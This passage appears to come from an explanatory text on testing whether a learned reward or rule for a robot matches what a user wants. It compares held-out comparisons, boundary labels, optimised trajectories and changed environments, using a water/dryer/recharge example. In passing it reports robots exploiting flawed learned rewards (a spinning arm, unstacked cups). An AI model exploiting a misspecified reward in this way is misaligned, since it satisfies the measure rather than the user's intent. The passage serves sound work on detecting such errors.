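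The number of comparisons also matters. If a rule agrees with all 20 held-out comparisons, we can be 95% confident only that it conflicts with fewer than about 14% of comparisons from the same source. The rewards that Tien and colleagues learned agreed with more than 86% of 1,770 new comparisons, but their robots still failed.

**Fresh labels near the boundary.** The evaluator takes a trajectory that the rule rejects, makes small changes, and asks the user to label the results. For example, adding one event anywhere in "water, recharge" gives ten different trajectories, including "water, plain, recharge", which exposes the lenient rule, and "water, dryer, recharge", which exposes the strict one. Labeling all ten therefore catches either error. Each rule disagrees with the drying rule on only one of the 64 possible three-event sequences, so labeling random sequences would probably take longer.

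For a numerical limit, the evaluator would choose trips just inside and just outside it. People find such cases hard to judge, so some should be labeled twice. The method also misses errors far from the boundary and any feature that the small changes do not alter.

**Optimised trajectories.** The evaluator has a planner find the best trajectory under the learned rule from each of several starting points, and the user labels each trajectory. Suppose the pool lies between the robot and the recharging tile, with plain tiles around it. The shortest route the lenient rule accepts goes through the water and misses the dryer, so a single label exposes the error. For a learned reward, this check would have revealed the spinning arm and the unstacked cups.

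It is much less effective against rules that are too strict. Under the strict rule, the planner finds a longer route around the pool. The user calls this route acceptable and never learns that the rule excludes a shorter one past the dryer.

The evaluator changes the environment and searches again for the best trajectory. If dryers and recharging tiles surrounded the original pool, the lenient rule would have passed any test limited to routes possible on that floor. Replacing some dryers with plain tiles would expose the error. The strict rule fails on a floor where every route to the recharging tile crosses water, because the planner finds no acceptable route.

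The colour swap used by Hwang and colleagues is a good test to copy, because changing one feature at a time shows which one the rule depends on. But evaluators will change only the features they suspect, so they will miss any correlation that those changes leave intact.

| Check | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out comparisons | caught if the user ranks a trajectory it rejects level with or above a wet recharge it accepts | caught if the user ranks a dried-off route level with or above a route it accepts |
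| Labels near the boundary | caught by "water, plain, recharge" | caught by "water, dryer, recharge" |
| Optimised trajectories | caught if the best route leaves the water over plain tiles | missed if a dry route exists |
| Changed environment | caught if the new floor has such a shortcut | caught if every route crosses water |

The user should judge the robot's actual behaviour, on video or in person, rather than the program's record of it. In the feeding task, a record that leaves out the food would look the same whether the person ate or the food fell on the floor. If two trajectories have identical records but opposite labels, and the labels stay the same when the question is repeated, the record is missing something the user cares about, and no rule based on it can be right.

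An evaluator who finds an error can add the new answers and run the program again. The next round of checks needs new trajectories, because the repaired rule already fits the ones that revealed the error. The 50 rounds of retraining by Tien and colleagues suggest that repairs may not be enough, and that the program may need different features instead of more answers.
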